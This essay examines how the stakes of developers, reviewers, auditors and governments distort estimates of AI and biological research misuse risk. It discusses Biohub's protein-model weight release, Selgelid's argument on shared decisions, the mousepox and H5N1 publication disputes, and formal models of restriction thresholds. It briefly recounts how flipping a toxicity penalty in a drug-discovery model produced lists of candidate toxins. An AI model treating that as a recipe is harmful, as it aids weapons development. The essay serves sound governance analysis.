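# How conflicts of interest distort judgements of AI misuse risk

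## What misuse potential is, and who judges it

The misuse potential of an AI system or a piece of research is how likely people are to use it to do harm, and how bad that harm would be. Someone has to estimate this before a release, and the people best placed to do so usually gain or lose by the answer. Such a stake is a conflict of interest, whether or not it distorts their judgement. Developers gain money, reputation or scientific credit when a system is released. Reviewers may take the blame for a disaster, but hardly anyone blames them if a medicine is never developed. These stakes can push an estimate down or up.

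In the spring of 2026, Biohub, a nonprofit biomedical research organisation in California, needed to make an estimate of this kind. Its researchers had trained ESMC, a model that learned patterns in proteins from about 2.8 billion sequences, and had used it to build ESMFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helps to design new ones. They had to decide whether to publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further for their own purposes. The case for publishing was strong. A candidate binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target in the body as many drugs do, typically takes three to four years to develop, and Biohub (2026) reported that ESMFold2 had cut the initial search to days. In laboratory tests against five targets in cancer and immunology, hit rates for its compact designs ranged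 from 36% to 88%.

Work like this is dual-use research, which people do for a good purpose but whose results could also cause serious harm. Wang, Huot and colleagues (2026) write in *Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating future pandemics* that the methods that speed up vaccines and therapies also create the risk. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes an example from chemistry. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that penalises molecules it predicts to be toxic, and reversed the penalty by swapping a 1 and a 0. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, they had a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX. To turn a molecule on the list into a weapon, somebody would still have to make the substance and spread it.

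Biohub had a safety team judge its model's misuse potential. The model card, Biohub's *ESMC 6B hf*, reports that the team tested for uplift on specific tasks relevant to misuse. Uplift is how much more a would-be attacker can do with an AI system than with the tools already available. Biohub then published the weights. It also runs the models on its own platform, where filters detect keywords and sequences that correspond to controlled pathogens and toxins. These filters are safeguards, measures that stop a released system from helping with harmful tasks, but they don't apply to people who download the weights. The developers took a different approach with an earlier model in the same series. They published a small version and offered the model through a hosted service, as Biohub's *ESM3* describes, and they removed viral data from the small version's training set, according to its model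 card, *esm3-sm-open-v1*.

### Why the estimate is hard

An uplift test needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. According to the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026), Biohub's long paper has a single page on biosecurity, which counts the model as safe because it predicted mutation sites in viral proteins no better than earlier models did. That measure is sensible for one task, but if every developer compares its model only with the last one published, many small steps can add up to a large uplift for which no single developer feels responsible. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) suggests that researchers disregard the thought that someone else will publish soon anyway and ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

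Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Misuse potential depends heavily on the size of this group, which nobody can survey. It also depends on defences. A software company can often patch a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user, but some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine. A rule of thumb that works for software may therefore mislead a biologist.

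Rare disasters also provide little evidence of how likely they are. Suppose each release of a powerful biological model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe. Fifty releases would still pass without one about 95% of the time (0.999^50). If the chance were 1 in 100,000, they would pass without one more than 99.9% of the time. Fifty releases without a catastrophe are therefore almost no help in telling the two risks apart, although one is a hundred times the other.

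Finally, a developer cannot take the weights back. Once users have them, they can copy, modify and redistribute the model beyond the developer's sight, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Much of what a model will be able to do therefore depends on its users. In a database of 1,196 biological models, Epoch AI's *expanding our analysis of biological ai models* counted 253 that were adapted from an existing model, 58 of them from ESM-2, the predecessor of ESMC. Users can also undo some safeguards this way, since further training on the missing data can restore an ability that a developer left out. A protein model also can't refuse a bad request the way a chatbot can. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), biological models have no representation of the user's intent, so preventing misuse has to depend mostly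 on controlling access. This is a severe case of what Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, call Collingridge's dilemma, after the author of a 1980 book on the control of technology. The dilemma is that people who act early lack information, but waiting for it means losing control.

### The judges

Up to five kinds of judge may assess a modern AI system before it reaches the public, though few systems are assessed by all five. The first are its authors, who know the model better than anyone else and gain publications, citations and promotion by releasing it. They are often the only ones who consider misuse. *Protein Set Transformer*, which presents a model of viral proteins, rates the model's biosecurity risk as low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. The authors decided which figures were relevant,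 though outsiders can check this one.

The other four are review bodies, meaning anyone whose task is to judge a project or release that others propose. Conference reviewers know little beyond the paper and the authors' answers to a checklist, and they have little to gain or lose personally. One such checklist includes a question about safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse. *Leveraging generative hallucination and biophysics-informed modeling for unified biomolecular sequence-structure co-design* (2026) answered "N/A", giving as its reason that it was releasing no new pretrained model. Under the checklist's guidelines, that answer means the paper poses no such risks, yet the paper also promised that any released code would carry a notice requiring biosafety screening before experimental use. Reviewers have only the authors' word to help them reconcile the two statements.

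Company safety teams can test a system before anyone outside sees it. Their pay and standing depend on an organisation that usually wants to release the system, though a disaster would damage them too. The stake need not be financial, since people can be as attached to a mission as to profit. Biohub, for example, is a charity whose co-founder, Priscilla Chan, has said that it rests on the belief that open science accelerates discovery.

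A third-party auditor is an organisation outside the developer that checks the developer's systems, practices or safety claims. What auditors know depends on the access they have. They stand to earn fees and repeat business, and to lose their reputation if they pass something dangerous. This arrangement risks capture, in which a review body comes to serve those it reviews, or another interested party, instead of the public. An Illinois law of July 2026 requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028 and includes rules meant to limit this risk. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that neither side may have a financial interest in the other and that payment may not depend on the result. However, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that the audit checks whether companies comply with their own standards,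 so an auditor could pass a developer whose standards were too lax.

Government evaluators may have intelligence about attackers that no company has. They can expect blame for an attack, but their government may also want the technology or the industry to flourish. Their access to the system may be limited. A White House executive order on cybersecurity, issued in June 2026, set up a process through which developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Trump and colleagues think 30 days is useful for software but a poor guide for biology, where an assessment may take weeks or months. Knowledge and stakes are spread unevenly, and the philosopher Michael Selgelid has argued that neither scientists nor governments should decide alone.

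### Restricting too little and too much

These judges can err through under-restriction, which means allowing work or a release whose expected harm exceeds its expected benefit, or through over-restriction, which means blocking or limiting one whose expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. Expected harm and benefit weight each possible outcome by its probability. In practice, a decision-maker has a restriction threshold, the probability of serious harm above which they will block or limit a release. A personal stake can raise or lower that threshold.

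Anderljung and Hazell, who define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes" and so leave out accidents, observe that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses hinders good ones as well. They call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose to judge it by multiplying two ratios:

- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
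- Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

A product above 1 means that the restriction prevents more harm than it destroys benefit, leaving aside the cost of running it. (Their verbal definition of targetedness turns the fraction upside down, but the formula fits their argument, in which a higher ratio favours restriction.)

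Suppose, for example, that a protein-design model would bring its legitimate users 1,000 units of benefit and cause 50 units of expected harm through misuse, a value ratio of 0.05. Keeping the model secret would end all use and all misuse, so the targetedness ratio is 1, the product is 0.05, and secrecy is clearly over-restriction. Vetting users might stop 80% of the misuse and lose 2% of the use. That gives a targetedness ratio of 40 and a product of 2, because vetting prevents 40 units of harm while losing 20 units of benefit. If the expected harm were 2,000 units instead, open release would be under-restriction, but a service for vetted users would still bring 980 units of benefit against 400 of harm. All of this depends on the developer keeping the weights, since nobody can vet the people who pass copies around.

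The choice is therefore wider than whether to publish. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divide it into what to release, when, and to whom. Staged release uses all three. A developer first gives a system to a few vetted users, or releases a weaker version, and widens access as evidence comes in. Access can also vary by ability. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests of what AI agents can do in biology, proposes suppressing everywhere the ability to evade the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders, and offering other abilities, such as controlling laboratory robots, in tiers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also favours tiers, but adds that a model must not be released at all if it cannot be released safely. Read strictly, that rule ignores the benefits of release. It would forbid the first release in the example above,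 which was worth making even without vetting.

Restrictions on what a model can do, or on who may use it, tend to be blunt, as Anderljung and Hazell concede, because they apply long before anyone knows what a user will do. A question about how to break into a network may come from a criminal or from the person whose job is to protect it. Anderljung and Hazell consider such restrictions justified when other measures are not enough, the potential harm is high, and a well-aimed restriction is available. They think toxin prediction meets these conditions. The trade-off between safety and legitimate use also depends on the quality of the safeguard. In tests of how chatbots handle biological questions, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that a model can become safer without refusing more legitimate requests. Protein models cannot refuse requests, but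 a developer who hosts one can screen what users put into it, and NTI's *Risky Business* presents a method for doing so.

### Interest, bias and ignorance

When a judge gets misuse potential wrong, critics often point to the judge's interests. The error may come from a conflict of interest, bias or ignorance. A conflict of interest is a fact about someone's situation. Bias is a tendency to err in one direction, whatever the cause. Ignorance is a lack of relevant information, and it can lead a judge to either overestimate or underestimate misuse potential.

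A conflict of interest can exist without the other two. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life, had good reason to want the strongest model they could build. But they understood the danger and left viruses that infect human cells out of the training data, accepting a weaker model. Trump and colleagues report that the omission worsened its predictions about human viruses. A sceptic could reply that caution also earns developers credit, so they had interests on both sides, but the wish for a stronger model did not decide this choice.

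People can be biased without having a stake in the outcome. A retired virologist, for example, might own no shares, want no grant and have read all the evidence relevant to a new model. But if she once worked through a deadly outbreak, she might have rated viral research as more dangerous than her evidence supports ever since. Removing conflicts of interest from a committee would not change her judgement. Disagreement alone is not evidence of bias either. Whittlestone and Ovadya trace many disputes over publication to different beliefs about whether restriction works and different expectations about how soon more dangerous systems will arrive.

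The *Five Things* newsletter is a fair example of judgement limited by ignorance alone. Its author had no evident stake in Biohub's release and was enthusiastic about the science while alert to the danger. The developers knew whether they had filtered pathogen proteins out of the training data, but he could only presume that they had, as Biohub's researchers had done before. Biohub's model card for ESMC names the databases that supplied the training sequences and mentions no such filter.

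The three call for different remedies, and the Illinois law treats two of them separately. It bars financial ties and also requires auditors to have demonstrated competence in the safety of frontier models. But a model's developers tend to have both the most information and the largest stake, while outsiders with no stake usually have little information. This makes even simple evidence hard to interpret. Epoch AI found documented risk assessments for only 2.5% of the biological models in its database, most of which came from universities. Some of the remaining developers may have considered misuse, rightly seen little danger and written nothing down. Others may have ignored the risk because they wanted to publish, and some may never have thought of it. Separating these explanations would require comparing people who have the same information but different stakes.

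## The argument that neither scientists nor governments should decide alone

Michael Selgelid, in *A Tale of Two Studies* (2007), argued that some research is too dangerous to publish, that scientists are in no position to know which, and that governments alone will not strike a fair balance either. Selgelid (2009), in *Governance of dual-use research*, gave his reasons in more detail. He was writing about biology, where the decision was usually whether a journal should print a result that could help someone make a weapon. His argument has six premises:

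1. When publication would advance science but endanger security, neither goal has absolute priority, so somebody has to weigh them.
2. Scientists lack the training, and often the secret information, to estimate the danger.
3. Scientists need publications to advance their careers.
4. Scientists tend to value science over security because of what they do for a living.
5. Officials and security experts tend to value security over science for the same kind of reason.
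6. Officials may not know enough science to see what a study is worth.

Selgelid concludes that neither scientists nor governments should decide alone. He also fears that censorship of science might spread to other kinds of speech, but his conclusion does not depend on this fear.

The premises describe different problems. A briefing could give scientists the information they lack, and their need to publish ends with their careers, but they may still value science over security after both. Selgelid's 2009 paper describes no interest among officials comparable to the scientists' career interest. *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) does describe one, the regulator's fear of being blamed for a disaster.

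### What scientists could not know about mousepox

Selgelid's main example of missing information is a 2001 study in the *Journal of Virology*. Australian researchers wanted a virus that would sterilise mice, which periodically overrun parts of the country, and they inserted a mouse gene that helps regulate the immune system into the mousepox virus. *Dual-use decision making* (Evans, 2015) reports that the altered virus killed every vaccinated mouse and 60% of the genetically resistant ones. Smallpox is a related virus, and vaccination was then the only defence against it, so the finding suggested a way to make vaccine-resistant smallpox.

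Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, break an estimate of the danger into separate questions. Microbiologists could judge whether the technique would work on smallpox, and public health experts could judge how bad an outbreak would be. Neither group had special knowledge of whether terrorists could obtain smallpox, which officially exists in only two secure laboratories, or whether they had the skill and desire to alter it. Governments kept secret whatever they knew about leaks from old Soviet stocks.

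A gap like this can outweigh everything the scientists do know. Suppose a journal's editors put the chance that the technique works on smallpox between 20% and 40%, but can only say that the chance of terrorists obtaining the virus is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. Their estimate of the chance of both then runs from 1 in 250 to 1 in 500,000. Perfect knowledge of the microbiology would narrow that range by only a factor of two, so the highest estimate would still be 1,000 times the lowest.

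The American Medical Association took the opposite view in its guidelines on misuse, saying that researchers are "arguably in the best position" to assess how others might misapply their work. Miller and Selgelid partly agree, because people who know a discovery well may be the best at seeing how it could become a weapon, though many life scientists have never thought about it. But judging whether anyone will build that weapon takes a different skill.

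The information premise has a weakness that Selgelid half acknowledges when he writes that security experts hold the relevant information "if anyone" does. If nobody knows whether smallpox has leaked, giving officials a say adds no knowledge. If officials do know, they could brief a few scientists with security clearance and let those scientists decide. The mousepox case is therefore a good argument for sharing information, but Selgelid needs the premises about careers and values to show that officials should also share the decision.

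### Voluntary review and the 1918 influenza virus

When Selgelid wrote, American policy left publication decisions largely to scientists and journals. The US National Research Council had recommended this in 2004 in the Fink report, named after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The report listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen easier to transmit. The council called for training, a national advisory board, and review of proposals by research institutions' existing biosafety committees. But it opposed government control of publication, arguing that censorship would slow research and its benefits.

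There are good reasons to let scientists decide what to publish. Other scientists need a study's methods to check it, and vaccine developers need to understand the pathogen they are targeting. Scientists also have a reason to govern themselves well, since a scandal would invite stricter rules. But self-restraint may fail if even one group refuses to take part. In the early days of nuclear physics, Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep results on the chain reaction secret, but other physicists made similar discoveries and published them.

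The new National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) got its first test in 2005, when *Science* was about to publish a paper on the reconstruction of the influenza virus that killed between 20 and 100 million people in 1918–19. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the journal had consulted the heads of three government health and research bodies, who all thought the benefits far outweighed the risks. At the last minute the US health secretary, Michael Leavitt, insisted that the board examine the paper too. Its members voted unanimously for publication. Donald Kennedy, the journal's editor-in-chief, then wrote that he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it. He relied on a presidential directive under which research stays open unless the government classifies it.

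Kennedy's remark shows how little force the review had. Everyone he consulted agreed with him, and he was partly making a point about who had the legal authority, so the remark is not evidence that he chose wrongly. Editors have a stake in publication, since Evans and colleagues count publishers' profits among the pressures to publish. The officials Kennedy consulted ran health and research bodies, so the case doesn't show what intelligence officers would have advised. Paul Keim, a microbiologist who sat on the board and later chaired it, has said he wishes its members had had more time.

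### The H5N1 papers

Six years later the same board faced a harder case. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) explains that H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but did not spread from person to person. Health officials feared that it might evolve to do so, and in 2006 a panel convened by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, made this question a research priority. The NIH then funded Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, who each produced a version of the virus that could spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans.

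Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* (2012) gives the fullest account of what followed. The board received the two manuscripts in October 2011 and spent five and a half weeks on them. It advised the journals to publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The vote was unanimous, according to the review *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (2024). Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, at first strongly doubted that anything should be withheld, but came to think the experiments were too easy to repeat.

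Many flu researchers objected that health workers needed the mutation data to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that vaccine developers needed it too. In January 2012, 39 researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they eventually extended to a year. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, most of them academic flu researchers, recommended full publication. The NIH asked the board to reconsider, and in late March the board voted unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

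In the meantime, the researchers had made clear that the viruses were not necessarily lethal to ferrets. According to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*, the board also received confidential evidence about risks and benefits, although the revised papers contained no new data. Francis Collins, the NIH director, told members that export controls and freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to quickly set up selective sharing, which the board had previously recommended. That left them with the choice of recommending that everything be published or nothing.

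Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher and one of the dissenters, thought the NIH had arranged the outcome. He wrote to Amy Patterson, the NIH official who directed the board, that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". As Maher reported in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* (2012), Osterholm complained that the speakers included researchers with an interest in the decision, and that the organisers had not invited the disinterested experts he had suggested. Patterson disagreed with his complaints.

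### Which side was biased?

The scientists had a stake. Murdock and Koepsell's *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* (2014) points out that Fouchier stood to gain visibility and career prospects from publishing in a leading journal, while others bore the risk. Supporters of the work may also have overstated its benefits. Evans notes that the same mutations can have different, even opposite, effects in other flu strains, so they are a doubtful guide to how a wild virus will behave. He adds that a better vaccine would do limited good in a pandemic if manufacturers could not make enough of it. His earlier paper, *Great Expectations* (2013), argued that appeals to scientific freedom were not enough to rule out censorship in this case.

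However, the facts fit Selgelid's two camps poorly. The board that first voted to withhold the details included many biologists, so a preference for science did not determine their judgement. Scientists outside the board were also divided. The officials did not show the bias towards security that he predicts, either. The agency that reopened the question had commissioned the research and managed the board, and it funded some of the board's members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who voted to publish both papers, admitted that he had thought about the risk of offending a funder, though he said he had followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". If there was a conflict of interest within the government, it favoured publication.

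The reversal is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. A member who ranked restricted access first, full publication second and no publication last would have voted to restrict in November and to publish in March without changing their mind about the danger. Keim and several colleagues said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access. Pressure from funders could also have produced the same votes. Comparing the votes of members with and without NIH grants would be a better test, but still not a strong one, because only 18 votes were cast on Fouchier's paper. There is better evidence that the process favoured publication than that publication was a mistake, and much of the evidence about the process comes from a member who was outvoted.

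The case also weakens the premise about information, because a secret briefing can evidently sway a panel while telling its members little. The board's members received a classified security briefing before the second vote. Osterholm, who had worked on biosecurity for the health department for 20 years, called it useless and one of the most incomplete he had ever attended, but he thought it had influenced many of his colleagues.

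### Dividing the work, or the decision

If scientists are poor judges of misuse, one answer is to relieve them of the task. Douglas (2014) examines this idea in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*. He defines scientific isolationism as the view that people may make scientific decisions without morally appraising how others are likely to use the results. He rejects this view in its general form by comparing knowledge with other tools. Hardly anyone thinks that an arms manufacturer may ignore what its customers will do with the weapons, even though it does not intend misuse and cannot predict it with certainty.

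Douglas thinks the most promising defence of isolationism is the division of moral labour, an idea familiar from John Rawls's political philosophy. A defence lawyer may argue one side of a case because the court is responsible for justice as a whole. In the same way, scientists could pursue knowledge while an expert body decided which research was too dangerous. The body could combine scientific, security and ethical expertise and assess whole kinds of research at once. Scientists' preference for science would then do no more harm than a lawyer's loyalty to a client.

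Douglas finds two difficulties with the arrangement. First, it works only if the other side does its part, and most research funders and ethics committees do not consider misuse. Second, even with good regulators, asking scientists for a quick check when the danger is clear and severe would take little effort and might prevent a lot of harm. The H5N1 research illustrates both. A member of the panel that set the research priorities recalled that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface", although the experiments matched at least two of the seven kinds on the Fink report's list. They attracted wide concern only when Fouchier described his results at a conference in September 2011. Outside judges can do little until an insider reports a concern, even if the insiders are biased.

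Self-governance had not been fully tried either. In 2007 the board had proposed that researchers screen their own projects from the start, but according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the government had given no official response by the time the H5N1 papers arrived. The voluntary pause of 2012 counts in the scientists' favour. Douglas observes that any of them could have broken it, and they held to it for a year. But they belonged to a small field and announced the pause during a public dispute, so it is uncertain evidence of what a larger, less visible community would do.

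Miller and Selgelid compare five ways of allocating the decision, from least to most restrictive. The table describes how each would work in universities.

| Option | Who permits the research | Who decides on publication | Licences, compulsory training and staff checks | Miller and Selgelid's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomy of the individual scientist | Researcher | Researcher and editor | No | Rejected |
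| 2. Institutional control | Biosafety committee | Researcher and editor | No | Rejected |
| 3. Institutional and governmental control | Biosafety committee | Researcher and editor | Yes | Left open |
| 4. Independent authority | Independent authority, above the committees | Independent authority | Yes | Left open |
| 5. Governmental control | Government | Government | Yes | Rejected |

In their view, complete autonomy for scientists ignores security, and governmental control gives too little weight to free inquiry. They reject institutional control because it leaves out licensing and compulsory training and has no advantage over option 3. The independent authority would consist of scientists, security experts and ethicists. The security experts would have the highest feasible security clearance, and governments could not normally overrule the authority.

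Miller and Selgelid's refusal to choose between options 3 and 4 is hard to reconcile with Selgelid's argument that neither scientists nor governments should decide alone. Option 3 leaves publication decisions to researchers and editors, and Miller and Selgelid concede that bias and conflicts of interest would remain. Only option 4, the independent authority, meets Selgelid's condition. They hesitate to choose it because it also has drawbacks. It would rule on publication after the work was done, so researchers might avoid important subjects for fear that they could never publish the results. Less bias is therefore one advantage of a shared decision, but a government would still have to weigh it against lost research and academic freedom.

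### From interests to errors

A person can have a stake in an answer and still be right. The scientists who wrote the 1918 paper wanted it published, and so did nearly everyone who reviewed it. Miller and Selgelid cite the Tuskegee syphilis study and cases of fraud to show that scientists cannot always govern themselves. Those cases involve the mistreatment of patients and dishonesty, so they aren't evidence that scientists misjudge what terrorists will do.

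Selgelid can reply that he only needs to show that bias is likely, just as courts replace a judge whose brother is a party to the case without proving that the judge would rule unfairly. But a replacement judge can read the same file, whereas a panel that excludes virologists loses much of what it needs to know about a virus. The size of the bias therefore matters. Selgelid does not estimate it, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments on self-serving judgement.

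Selgelid's claim about values raises a deeper problem, because calling a preference a bias assumes that a correct weighting exists. Scientists may value knowledge highly because they understand it better than other people do. His premise that neither goal has absolute priority excludes only the extremes, so someone who gives discovery twice the usual weight still satisfies it. The different values of scientists and officials are a good reason to hear both groups, since the public has to live with the result, but they do not prove that either group is mistaken.

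Putting both groups on one panel doesn't guarantee that their errors cancel, either. Suppose publishing a paper would do 100 units of good and 60 units of expected harm, so a journal should publish it. Everyone agrees on the benefit, but the scientists put the harm at 30 and the officials at 120. A panel that averages the estimates gets 75 and publishes. If the officials had said 180, the average would have been 105 and the panel would have blocked a worthwhile paper. The outcome also depends on the voting rule. The officials prevail if either group can block publication, and the scientists prevail if both groups must agree to block it.

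The errors will not cancel at all if both groups lean the same way. Miller and Selgelid worry that a government may want dangerous research to go ahead in secret, for example for biodefence. Officials and the scientists they fund would then share an interest in starting it. The H5N1 case is some evidence that mixing the groups is not enough, because the NSABB was already a mixed panel. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* lists microbiology, public health, national security, law enforcement and scientific publishing among the board members' fields. That mixture did not prevent the dispute over who had chosen the speakers or give the members control over which options they could vote on.

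### When a company holds the information

The company that builds an AI system holds most of the relevant information, so officials depend on that company to learn how much the system would help an attacker. In Selgelid's account, officials may fail to recognize the value of a study, but with an AI system they may fail to recognize the danger as well.

Murdock and Koepsell describe the H5N1 affair as a principal–agent problem, in which a principal (here the NIH) engages an agent (Fouchier's laboratory) that knows more about the work and has different aims. They argue that the NIH could have avoided some of the trouble by examining the methods more closely, or by making Fouchier spell out the possible results before he started. A government that has not paid for an AI model has no grant to attach such conditions to. Biology has a similar gap. Epstein points out that even the 2024 US policy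 on enhanced pathogens covers only government-funded research. Extending it to private laboratories would take new regulations or a new law.

The company's interests also differ from a scientist's. Academic careers reward publication, so the fear was that biologists would disclose too much. Miller and Selgelid observe that industrial researchers often keep their discoveries secret, which may keep dangerous details from terrorists but also prevents the public from seeing how risky the work is. An AI company can keep a model's details secret and still sell access to millions of people. It may therefore gain both from spreading the capability and from saying little about the risks.

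This strengthens the case for Miller and Selgelid's independent authority. Under option 3, companies would decide for themselves whether to release their results, and academic freedom, the main reason for leaving that choice to university researchers, hardly applies to a commercial product. But an authority that saw only what the company chose to show it would be in the same position as the editors who had to judge the mousepox paper. It would need a right to the company's information before it could hold an informed vote. Miller and Selgelid proposed a modest duty of this kind, under which companies that make viral genes to order would have to report any request involving an organism that could serve as a weapon of mass destruction. They thought the rule feasible in Western countries but far harder to enforce in China and India, where companies already did much of the work.

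## How a stake in the outcome moves the threshold for restriction

Selgelid's argument predicts which way scientists and officials will lean, but not how far. A simple model can show how the size of their error depends on their stake in the outcome, and why two people who agree about the danger of a release can still disagree about whether to allow it.

### Three thresholds for one release

Suppose that releasing an AI system would bring society a benefit B and would lead, with probability p, to a harm of size H. The expected harm is p × H, so society gains from the release if B is greater than p × H, which is the same as saying that p is below B/H. That ratio is society's restriction threshold. Now suppose that whoever decides receives only a share b of the benefit and bears only a share h of the harm. A decision-maker who cares about nothing else will allow the release if b × B is greater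 than p × h × H, which gives a personal threshold of

(b/h) × (B/H)

The figures in the table are invented, with a benefit of 100 units and a possible harm of 10,000. The last two columns show each party's expected gain or loss from the release at two levels of risk.

| Decision-maker | b | h | Threshold | If p = 0.2% | If p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 1 | 1 | 1% | +80, allow | −400, block |
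| Developer | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10% | +49, allow | +25, allow |
| Reviewer | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.05% | −3, block | −99, block |

The developer and the reviewer disagree about every release with a risk between 0.05% and 10%, a 200-fold range, even if they estimate the same risk. The developer is right about releases below 1%, and the reviewer is right about those above it. They agree about releases outside this range, so a conflict of interest does no damage when a release is very safe or very dangerous.

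The benefit and risk of a release must be measured against what would happen if the developer withheld the system, because some people would get a similar one elsewhere. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models this by giving each group a random waiting time for a substitute. At Commey's baseline rates, well-resourced attackers wait 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of those attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders, so a release would add less to the attackers' access than to the defenders'. Casual attackers rarely find substitutes, so they would gain almost the full capability from a release. Commey chose the rates for illustration, and nobody has measured them.

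The direction of the error depends on the ratio of the decision-maker's share of the benefit (b) to their share of the harm (h), not on the size of the stake. A founder who would receive half the benefit and bear half the harm would use society's threshold, and so would an official with a thousandth of each. The common argument that AI companies release too much because they do not bear all the harm therefore also needs evidence that their share of the benefit is larger than their share of the harm. Kolt (2024) writes that organisations building AI are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms it causes, and *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) shows in a model that companies adopt a new technology inefficiently if they do not bear all the damage. Both points concern only h. A company that bore 5% of the harm and kept 5% of the benefit, with the rest of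 the benefit going to its customers, would still choose correctly. Competition makes it more likely that a company's share of the benefit is the larger one, since sales taken from a rival are a gain to the company but not to society.

Limited liability makes the distortion worst where the harm is largest. Suppose the developer in the table can lose at most 500 units before it goes bankrupt, which is 5% of a harm of 10,000. If the possible harm were 100,000, society's threshold would fall from 1% to 0.1%, but the developer would still lose only 500, so its threshold would stay at 10%.

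A company's interest can also favour restriction. Commey points out that keeping a model on the company's own servers protects subscription revenue and control over users, so a company may restrict access more than society would want. A company may also be too willing to publish the weights if doing so undercuts a competitor or sets a technical standard while other people bear the harm from misuse. The shares b and h therefore depend on the decision, and may differ for each form of release even within the same company.

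### A wrong threshold or a wrong estimate

A developer who releases a system with a 5% chance of disaster may know the risk and accept it because their threshold is 10%. Another developer may use society's threshold of 1% but release the same system because they believe the chance is only 0.5%. Dividing every risk estimate by ten has the same effect on decisions as multiplying the threshold by ten, so an outsider who sees only the decisions cannot tell which error the developer made.

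The two errors call for different remedies. If the law made the developer bear half the harm instead of a twentieth, their threshold would fall from 10% to 1%. That would correct a developer who knew the risk and accepted it, but not one who sincerely believed that a 5% risk was 0.5%, because they would expect to pay only a tenth as often as they really would. That developer needs better evidence, or someone else to make the estimate. Better evidence wouldn't change the decision of a developer who already has the right figure and is willing to run the risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles identify both obstacles in their work on regulating AI. They argue that taxes meant to correct developers' incentives are hard to apply if limited liability protects the developers or if developers hold different beliefs from the rest of society.

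The same person can set the threshold too high and underestimate the risk, and the effects of the two errors multiply. If a developer restricts a system only when the estimated risk of disaster reaches 10%, and those estimates are a tenth of the true risk, the developer will release any system that isn't certain to cause a disaster.

A regulator could try to separate the errors by asking for estimates of p before anyone discusses the decision. If developers gave the same estimates as people with no stake but still wanted to release more, their thresholds would be the likely cause. But developers who know how the estimates will be used may skew them.

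### Why "safe" may tell a reviewer little

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that a speaker can make without any direct loss and that the listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model, in which a sender who knows the true value of something sends a message to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. If the two want different things, the sender will not credibly report the exact value, and at most reveals which of several ranges it lies in.

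A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare works through a simple version, which can be reversed to fit the release of an AI system. Suppose the system's danger is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The reviewer wants restrictions that match the danger, and the developer wants them looser by 0.1. If the reviewer believed exact reports, a developer who found a danger of 0.5 would report 0.4. The reviewer knows this, so he or she doesn't believe exact reports.

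A cruder report can still be credible. Suppose "safe" means a danger below 0.7 and "dangerous" means a danger above it, and the reviewer responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.35 or 0.85. A developer whose system is at exactly 0.7 would like restrictions of 0.6. That is halfway between the two responses, so the developer has no reason to prefer either message. Below 0.7 the developer does better by saying "safe", and above it by saying "dangerous". "Safe" covers more than twice as wide a range as "dangerous", so it is the vaguer message. If the developer wanted restrictions looser by 0.25 or more, no message would be credible.

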